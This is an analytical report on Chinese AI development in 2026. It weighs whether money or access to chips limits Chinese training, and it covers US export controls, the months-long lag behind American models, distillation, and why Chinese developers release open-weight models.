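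The calculation also leaves out the biggest Chinese spenders. If ByteDance spends its full $70 billion and the equipment lasts four years, the new capacity would cost $17.5 billion a year, before electricity and staff. Using only 15 percent of that capacity for research would match the $2.6 billion in the table.

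## Does money or access to chips limit Chinese training more?

Until 2026, money limited most Chinese AI startups more than access to chips did. Chips were the tighter limit for the largest technology companies, which had more cash than they could spend on the chips available to them. DeepSeek has since raised so much money that chips are probably its tighter limit too. US rules that took effect in November 2026 will make chips harder to get even for developers that can afford them.

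### When an input is the binding limit

Money or access to chips is the binding limit on training if more of it would let a developer use more compute, while more of the other would not. In the simplest case, a developer gets the number of chips it can pay for or the number it can obtain, whichever is smaller.

Renting a chip at $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year, so a developer with $175 million can rent 10,000 chips for a year. If suppliers can offer only 6,000, the developer is limited by chips, because it spends $105 million and has no way to spend the other $70 million on compute. If suppliers can offer 20,000, the developer is limited by money, because it can pay for only half of them.

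Real markets are less clear-cut, because buyers can usually find a few more chips at a higher price. Suppose all Chinese developers together spend 100 billion yuan on 500,000 chips, or 200,000 yuan each. If they double their spending and sellers can find only 10 percent more chips, the price rises to about 364,000 yuan per chip and compute grows by 10 percent. But if only one startup, with 1 percent of the market, doubles its budget, it gets almost twice as many chips, mostly by outbidding others.

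Money can limit a single startup even when chips limit China as a whole. People probably disagree about which matters more partly because they have different buyers in mind.

### What Chinese companies could buy in 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the rules. It relaxed them in January 2026 for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is powerful enough to train advanced models. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials now judge each licence application separately instead of presuming they will refuse it. Exporters must certify, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply.

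Washington approved sales of Nvidia AI chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips pass through the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff.

Beijing then became an obstacle as well. It wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In January, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported that Beijing had urged some of them to pause H200 purchases and use domestic chips. Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

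About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Based on Nvidia's accounts, the company would have received only $4,000 per chip if it had sold all of them under licence that quarter. Either most of the stockpile was not part of those sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

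### The case that chips are the limit

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave the best-known statement of this view in a July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated. He said that money had never been a problem for DeepSeek, but the ban on advanced chips was. At the time, his hedge fund paid for everything and DeepSeek had no plans to raise money. His answer is good evidence about DeepSeek in 2024, but not about startups without a hedge fund behind them.

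By 2026 Liang seems to have given a more mixed answer. According to minutes of an investor meeting described in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, he traced every Chinese disadvantage in talent, models and applications to a shortage of compute. He attributed that shortage to both limits on buying advanced chips and lower Chinese investment in AI. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Yicai Global published its report. In Momentum Asia's *Full Transcript of DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng’s Fundraising Meeting*, he expects the shortage of skilled people to pass because the industry can train new ones in two or three years.

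Larger companies have complained of shortages too. At a conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American compute was 10 to 100 times as large as China's. He said in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* that serving existing customers already used up most of what his side had, while OpenAI and others could put huge amounts into research on the next generation.

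A company can be short of compute because it lacks money or because it can't get enough chips. Lack of money is an unlikely explanation for Alibaba's shortage, because it had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan over three years.

The H200 sales are stronger evidence. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 of the chips by November, AsiaOne reports. A Chinese university paid 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) apiece for two H200 cards in October, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Bulk buyers presumably pay less, but even at that price, 10,000 cards would cost about $650 million, less than 1% of ByteDance's planned capital expenditure.

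Leia Wang argued in ChinaTalk that US limits on outbound investment would do little to slow China's AI industry because funding supply "is not the binding constraint." In her view, the industry already has more capacity than the home market can absorb and mainly needs customers abroad. That may well be right for the industry as a whole, with its many robot makers and near-identical models, but it doesn't show that a developer trying to train a frontier model has enough money.

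Her account describes idle data centres even though China is short of chips. They are probably idle because many of them hold older chips spread over separate sites, which are of little use for a frontier training run.

### The case that money is the limit

DeepSeek's spending is the best evidence on this side. Its infrastructure bill for the first seven months of 2026 was nine times its bill for all of 2025. Chip prices rose steeply, but even if DeepSeek paid three times as much for each unit of compute, it still got three times as much compute in those seven months as in all of 2025. It could not have done that if it had already been buying every chip it could find.

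This shows only that DeepSeek could have spent more in 2025. Liang may have chosen not to, since he was rich enough to put 20 billion yuan into the company the following June.

Other startups, including Zhipu and MiniMax, had less choice. Both listed in Hong Kong while still making heavy losses, and each raised only a little over half a billion dollars. They would have had little reason to list if they already had more cash than they could spend. ChinaTechNews (2026) also reports that Chinese AI companies struggle to raise money from non-state sources.

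Chinese technology companies' capital expenditure is less than a fifth of that of American ones, but the gap may not reflect a shortage of money, because they might spend more if they could buy the chips they wanted. The size of the 2026 funding rounds is also ambiguous evidence, since it shows both that DeepSeek needed far more money than it had and that investors would supply it. After a round of 105.5 billion yuan, a shortage of money is a much less convincing explanation for anything DeepSeek fails to train.

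The way chips were divided within China also suggests that money mattered for startups. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that China had about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and the United States about 75 percent. It put DeepSeek's share at barely 1 percent and OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent. China therefore had many times more chips than DeepSeek used, and DeepSeek could have bid for more of them if it had had more money.

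### Gwern's argument about demand

In November 2024, the essayist Gwern offered another explanation in *The State of Chinese AI* (Gwern, 2024). An economist had asked him whether low wholesale prices for advanced chips in China reflected weak demand or widespread evasion of the controls. He answered that it was mostly weak demand. If chips had been the binding limit, buyers would have pushed the price up.

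He argued that few people in China wanted to take the risk of frontier AI. Customers would not pay much for it, founders could lose their homes if a startup failed, and companies preferred to copy what had already worked elsewhere. He thought the controls made it harder to assemble a very large cluster, but that lifting them would not change the overall situation. He called this an extreme version of the pessimistic case and said he did not believe it too strongly.

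A commenter on *China-AI forecasts*, an earlier forum post, argued that lack of money can hardly explain why Chinese developers were already behind when training a leading model cost only hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Gwern proposed three tests, and his predictions seem to have been right on two of them. After 12 months, the world's best AI data centre was very probably not in China, given how much more American companies were spending. After 18 months, Chinese models were not so undeniably better that people turned to them for their hardest tasks. He was wrong on the six-month test, because he had expected the result that everyone rushed to imitate to come from outside China, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The tests don't show that his explanation was right, because someone who blamed the chip controls would have made the same predictions.

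Prices are a better guide, and their recent rise counts against his view. EconoTimes reports that by late October 2026, a mainland quote for an eight-chip H200 server was about three times what it had been a year earlier, a rise that weak demand for chips can't explain. This was an asking price, though, and chips may also have become more expensive outside China.

The H200 licences were nearly a test of his claim that lifting the controls would change little. Little did change, at least by November, but this was largely because Beijing held back imports of chips that Chinese companies wanted.

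His point about caution has held up better. At the January 2026 conference, Lin said that Chinese capital had historically favoured safer investments. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, complained there that Chinese businesses were less willing to pay for AI, and that Chinese teams invested much less in unproven ideas than in methods that already worked. Investors took more risks later that year, though mainly on a few leading companies.

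### How the controls make money go less far

The controls also raise the price Chinese developers pay for compute. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs them about 60 percent more than it would without the controls. It also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025.

Suppose American companies spend $40 billion on compute and Chinese companies spend $10 billion. If a unit of compute costs $1 in the United States and $1.60 in China, the American companies get 40 billion units and the Chinese companies get 6.25 billion. The American companies get 6.4 times as much compute for 4 times the spending.

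| Case | Spending gap | Price difference | American compute per unit of Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates for 2025 | 4 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Same spending, no price difference | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Equal spending, same price difference | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Capital expenditure in 2026, same price difference | 5.8 | 1.6 | 9.2 |

In this calculation, spending matters more than price. Equal spending would cut the gap from 6.4 to 1.6, while equal prices would cut it only to 4. But the equal-spending case assumes that Chinese companies could buy four times as much compute without pushing up the price. If the supply were fixed, four times the money would buy the same compute at four times the price, and the gap would stay at 6.4.

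The last row uses Rhodium Group's estimates of capital expenditure, which are $139 billion for Chinese companies and about $800 billion for American ones. The result, 9.2, is close to the bottom of Lin's range. It is rough because capital expenditure includes buildings and power equipment, to which the 60 percent would not apply. The 60 percent also predates the 2026 price rises.

Chip controls can also reduce funding by raising the cost of compute. Suppose investors expect a new model to earn $1.5 billion over its life, and the compute for it costs $1 billion in the United States and $1.6 billion in China. Investors would fund the American developer, which could make a profit, but not the Chinese developer, which would lose money even if everything went well. The resulting lack of funding would look like a shortage of capital in China, so the 4 to 1 spending gap probably includes some of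 the effect of the chip controls.

Rising prices have also reduced the number of chips DeepSeek can buy with its new money. If it spent the whole October round on servers with eight Nvidia B300 chips each, it could buy about 56,000 chips at the earlier price of 15 million yuan per server, but about 44,000 at the later price of 19 million. It would also have to find that many chips for sale.

### Renting abroad and buying Chinese chips

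A Chinese developer with money could get around a shortage of chips at home by renting them over the internet from a data centre in another country, as long as a non-Chinese company owned the data centre. It could not simply buy the chips there, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US export controls, has required a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world since November 2023. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May.

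In November 2026 the US government moved to close this route, which BIS (2026) described as a way around the existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,840 units, so about 760 of these chips reach the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of roughly the same speed, 2.7 times as many.

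The rule counts linked data centres that function as one together, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work across them. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence to continue. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

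If BIS enforces the rule strictly, Chinese developers will lose much of their ability to rent large training clusters abroad. They could still rent smaller, separate groups of chips to serve customers, which would free some chips at home for training.

Chinese companies can also get around the export controls by using Chinese chips, but turning money into compute this way takes much longer. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that Huawei could make chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, though they relied on silicon wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A Huawei server system needed about twice the area of wafers and memory to match Nvidia's performance, which might double its cost. The group did not expect China to produce enough of its own chips to matter by 2027.

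The November rule may slow this down as well, since it also tightens controls on the manufacture of advanced chips for Chinese designers. People in the industry told Yicai Global that the rule could disrupt China's chip supply in the short term (*Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*, 2026). The severity of any disruption will depend on enforcement and on how much Chinese factories can produce.

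Chinese chips are more useful for running models than these problems suggest. Running a finished model is much easier than training one, since it doesn't require thousands of chips to work together for months. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to a new SenseTime model by the day of its release in November. The more customers a developer can serve with Chinese chips, the more Nvidia chips it has left for training.

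### Startups and large companies

The binding limit has differed between companies and has changed for some of them.

| Developers | Main limit up to 2025 | Main limit in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | Chips | Chips, with money close behind |
| DeepSeek | Chips in 2024, by Liang's account; in 2025, probably how much he chose to spend | Probably chips |
| Moonshot, StepFun and other leading startups | Money | Money, but less so |
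| Weaker startups | Money | Money |

Access to chips probably replaced money as DeepSeek's main limit between June and October 2026, when it raised about $23 billion. It can now pay for far more compute than it has ever used, just as Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed chips and Washington has restricted compute rentals. Moonshot may soon be in the same position, since investors valued it at $50 billion in October. Most other startups still wait months for funding, and a better supply of chips would help them mainly by making compute cheaper.

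For the large companies, chips have probably been the limit since 2023, when the success of ChatGPT gave them a reason to buy in bulk. But money would soon matter if Beijing let the chips in. At the price the university paid, 600,000 H200s would cost about 262 billion yuan. That is one and a half times the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 that total was negative. ByteDance could afford a large part of the stockpile, but the others would probably have to borrow or sell shares.

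## How do Chinese models stay close to American ones on less money?

The best Chinese models are about three to eight months behind the best public American ones, depending on the test. Their developers stay this close on much less money mainly because performance rises slowly with compute, so a developer with a tenth of the compute can build a model that is only somewhat worse. Developers can also save money by copying methods that American developers have already shown to work and by training on the outputs of stronger models. The real gap may be larger, because American developers probably have better unreleased models.

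### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates measure the gap between Chinese and American models as the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Yap writes that the lag fell from seven months at the start of 2026 to four by autumn, but the two figures come from different comparisons and are not evidence of a fall. The four months is Epoch AI's average gap since January 2026 between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so four months may be roughly right for China too. The gap between open and closed models was about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight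 models*, so it has grown slightly.

Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in March 2026, Lee reports. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) takes the same view in its headline. But a small percentage gap can represent many months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.0 and its GPT-5.5, released more than eight months later, scores 158.2, a difference of about 5 percent. The AI Index measures performance differently, so its 2.7 percent does not convert directly into months, but it is weak evidence of parity.

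The strongest Chinese model in late 2026 is probably Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares it with American models on the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until a better Chinese model appears.

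This method tends to understate the lag. Scores rise in jumps as new models come out, and Raschka counts back to the first American model that matched or beat Kimi's score. If American models had improved smoothly, they would have passed that score somewhat earlier. For this reason, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's models and compare the trends.

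CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found a much larger gap in April 2026, when it examined DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Comparison | Date | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, Epoch AI's index | Average since 2023 | 7 |
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI's index | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, CAISI's tests | April 2026 | 8 |
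| Open and closed models, Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and American models, Progress Index | December 2026 | 3 |

Carrying out cyberattacks seems to be a particular weakness. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2 percent in a test by British and American government institutes, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

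### Why public tests may understate the gap

When a test's questions are public, developers can tune a model for them, or the questions can end up in its training text by accident. Either way, the model will do better on the test than on new problems of the same kind.

CAISI's results fit this explanation fairly well. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI fixed its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

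| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 (percent) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Coding | 81 | 74 |
| PortBench (not public) | Coding | 78 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (mostly not public) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 32 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 points behind on the public coding test and 34 behind on the private one, which is the most informative comparison. But the widest gap was in hacking, on a test that CAISI does not list as private, so subject and difficulty also affect the gap.

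CAISI also combined the results into a rating on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12 times better. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong analyzing 17 benchmarks, finds the same pattern. It puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

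Kimi K3.1 Pro also lost ground when the tests changed. In late October it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026). A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index that gives 60 percent of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. Kimi scored 46 on it, and the gap grew to 12 points. By mid-November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about 62 and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

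Secrecy probably explains only part of that change. The new index also gives weight to a test of scientific research, on which Kimi scored 34 percent and the leading model scored 63 percent. Kimi K3 had also beaten every model except Claude Fable 5 on a fully private test of office work in July (Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026)).

Outside tests cannot cover models that developers have not released. eWeek reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, argued in January 2026 that the gap may be widening because American companies have many such models. If an American developer uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese developer waits only one month, a Chinese model that appears four months behind based on public releases is actually seven months behind.

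### What a tenfold cut in compute costs

Chinese developers can stay within months of the leaders because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Suppose a model's error rate on some test falls with training compute *C* according to

error = *k* × *C*<sup>−0.1</sup>,

where *k* is a constant. Cutting compute to a tenth multiplies the error rate by 10<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.26. A model that would have answered 80 percent of the questions correctly now answers about 75 percent correctly. The exponent here is only an illustration, but researchers generally find small exponents when they measure how language models improve with compute.

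Real models can do even better than this because methods improve between one model and the next. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, about an eleventh of its very rough estimate of 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the Capabilities Index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5.

However, that comparison leaves out the cost of experiments and what Moonshot could learn from models like GPT-5.

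### Copying, efficient designs and distillation

A clever method helps a developer catch up only if its rivals gain less from it. If both sides become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to developers it calls "compute-poor", which have roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute. MiniMax and Zhipu are examples, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined.

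**Efficient designs** do not pass the test very well, because American developers also build models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). By the usual estimate, training it takes about a 27th as much compute per token as training a model of the same size that uses every parameter.

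Kimi K3 also uses a new way of passing information between the layers of the network. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this design needed 20 percent less training compute to match a standard one (*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*). It would take about ten separate savings of that size to make up for a tenfold shortage. Moonshot published the method, so its American rivals can use it too.

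A shortage of compute pushes developers to look for savings, and they have less to lose when an experiment fails. Epoch AI still expects richer developers to find more of the important ideas, because they have more compute for testing ideas and can pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Lower pay makes a Chinese developer's budget go further, but the developer may lose some of the best researchers.

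**Following proven methods** saves money that would otherwise go on failed experiments. Knowing that an approach works can save a great deal, even if the inventor publishes few details. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

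But a copied method still needs a new training run, which might take three months, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend far more on experiments than on final runs, so copying hasn't removed the need for research. American developers can also copy Chinese ideas just as easily.

**Distillation**, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most promising route by Epoch AI's test, since the leaders have no stronger public model to learn from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to teach a smaller model much of what R1 can do.

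Distillation works better for some abilities than for others. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 97 percent on a mathematics test and 72 percent on difficult science questions. A distilled model with 14 billion parameters scored 94 percent in mathematics but only 59 percent in science. Developers also still have to train models through trial and error, which takes compute.

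American developers could make distillation harder by limiting who can use their best models, but blocking it completely looks difficult. Willison describes a Chinese market in cheap resold access to American models, where some buyers collect data for distillation. He also mentions the technology writer Ben Thompson's proposal to legalise distillation, at least for US companies. Thompson thinks it is hypocritical for developers to forbid others to train on their models' outputs when they trained those models on unlicensed data.

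Epoch AI's overall guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage several times over but does not remove it, and that the other two routes do little to help. We can turn this into a rough lag in months. Suppose the leaders' compute grows fourfold a year and better methods make each unit go 2.5 times as far, so that their effective compute grows tenfold. A developer with a tenth of their compute and the same methods is then exactly a year behind. If distillation makes its compute go three times as far, the lag is

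12 × log<sub>10</sub>(10 ÷ 3) ≈ 6.3 months.

This is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months, although the growth rates are only plausible guesses. If the gap in compute doubled to twentyfold, the lag would grow by 3.6 months. This is why Chinese models can be only modestly behind American ones despite far less funding.

Faster progress would shorten the lag without making the models more alike. If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, every lag in this example would be half as long, but the leaders' compute advantage would be the same.

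### Why Chinese developers give their models away

Open release helps a developer with few chips because other companies can run the model for users. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and seven providers were soon offering it on the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price. Moonshot gives up revenue this way, but it gets users it might not have been able to serve. Open release also lets Chinese developers build on each other's work instead of each paying to repeat it.

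Moonshot has started to claim some of that revenue. Under the Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to AI models and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to use the model commercially.

Chinese developers release model weights partly to save money, but they may also have political reasons. Alibaba, one of China's richest developers, kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May 2026 but released the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max in July. Thompson suggests that a speech by President Xi Jinping in favour of open source may have influenced the decision.

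Free or cheap models have found users. According to Yap, Chinese models' share of token traffic rose from 1.2 percent in 2024 to more than half by the summer of 2026. If that figure comes from OpenRouter, as such figures often do, it exaggerates their share of all AI use. Epoch AI points out that most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter.

### What scarce capital changed

Startups such as Baichuan and 01.AI probably stopped competing to train the largest models more because they lacked capital than because they lacked chips. The shortage of capital also pushed those that kept competing to look for money early, through stock market listings and licences like Moonshot's.

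Chinese models' low prices have more to do with competition and weak demand at home than with a shortage of capital. A shortage would normally push prices up, since a startup without reserves can't sell below cost for long. But Chinese developers compete with free models and with rich companies such as Alibaba, and few Chinese users pay for chatbots. Goldman Sachs estimates that China's big cloud companies earn 90 to 95 percent of their revenue at home, Lee reports, so they cannot easily make up for the weak home market with sales abroad.

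The price advantage is also smaller than it looks. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, but OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores 11 points higher on the new Intelligence Index. According to 송 (2026) in the South Korean outlet Wikitree, Kimi also writes longer answers and runs more slowly than Opus 5.5, though it was still 2.8 times cheaper per task. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a similar American model on five of seven tests, but up to 41 percent more on the other two.

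Chinese developers also have less compute left for research once they have served their users. At startups, the main cause until 2026 was a lack of money, while the largest companies were short of chips. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further instead of training a new model from scratch. This is a sensible way to save compute, but American developers also update their models between major releases, so the update is weak evidence of a compute shortage.

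Chips may now be taking over as the cause. EconoTimes reported in late November that US limits on advanced computing could delay Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, from November into 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from 6 months to 12 or more.

### Does the funding gap matter?

On one view, the funding gap hardly matters, because Chinese models have stayed close to American ones on less money. Some comparisons support this by showing that a large budget doesn't guarantee a good model. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, but Raschka found Amazon's best open model, Ergo, about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Within China, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, although their uncertainty ranges overlap.

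The gap may also matter little to customers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open and closed models can both do tasks that take a person less than about eight hours. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) warns that American developers may struggle to justify their high prices and the investment behind them if businesses can get most of what they need from cheaper models.

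Chinese developers save money partly by copying discoveries that American investors paid for. If nobody spent heavily on the next step, there would be less to copy. Closeness on public tests therefore does not show that China could have reached the frontier first on its present budget. At the conference where Tang spoke, researchers from Chinese companies gave a Chinese company less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful and thought the leading AI company could be Chinese by then.

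Others expect the funding gap to show as costs rise. Lee doubts that efficiency can offset the gap indefinitely, and Yap calls a lack of money the biggest threat to the next wave of Chinese models. Capital Economics' *China will win the AI race* quotes the economist Leah Fahy, who thinks Chinese models may stay competitive if developers can keep finding gains in algorithms, data and system design.

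Rising costs alone would not make China fall further behind. In the example above, the lag depends on the ratio between the two sides' compute, so it grows only if American budgets grow faster than Chinese ones. American AI venture funding clearly did grow faster in 2025, but the ratio of capital expenditure should improve slightly for China in 2026.

Recent trends are also inconclusive. Raschka's figures show the lag at release falling from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the gap Epoch AI measures between open and closed models grew slightly over part of that time. Chinese developers also raised much more money in 2026, so a shorter lag could mean either that money matters or that they never needed much of it. DeepSeek will be a better test in 2027, when it has had time to spend its new money, if it can get the chips.

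The second view is more plausible in its mild form, that a lack of money delays Chinese developers by months rather than years. If so, the 23 to 1 American advantage in private AI investment and the 2.7 percent difference in test scores are both poor measures of the American lead. Anyone describing the lead should give it as a length of time and specify the tests and models compared.

A lead of a few months could still become more valuable. Epoch AI notes that developers with more compute can run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research. If the speedup becomes large, the gap in model capabilities could widen even if the gap in compute stays the same.
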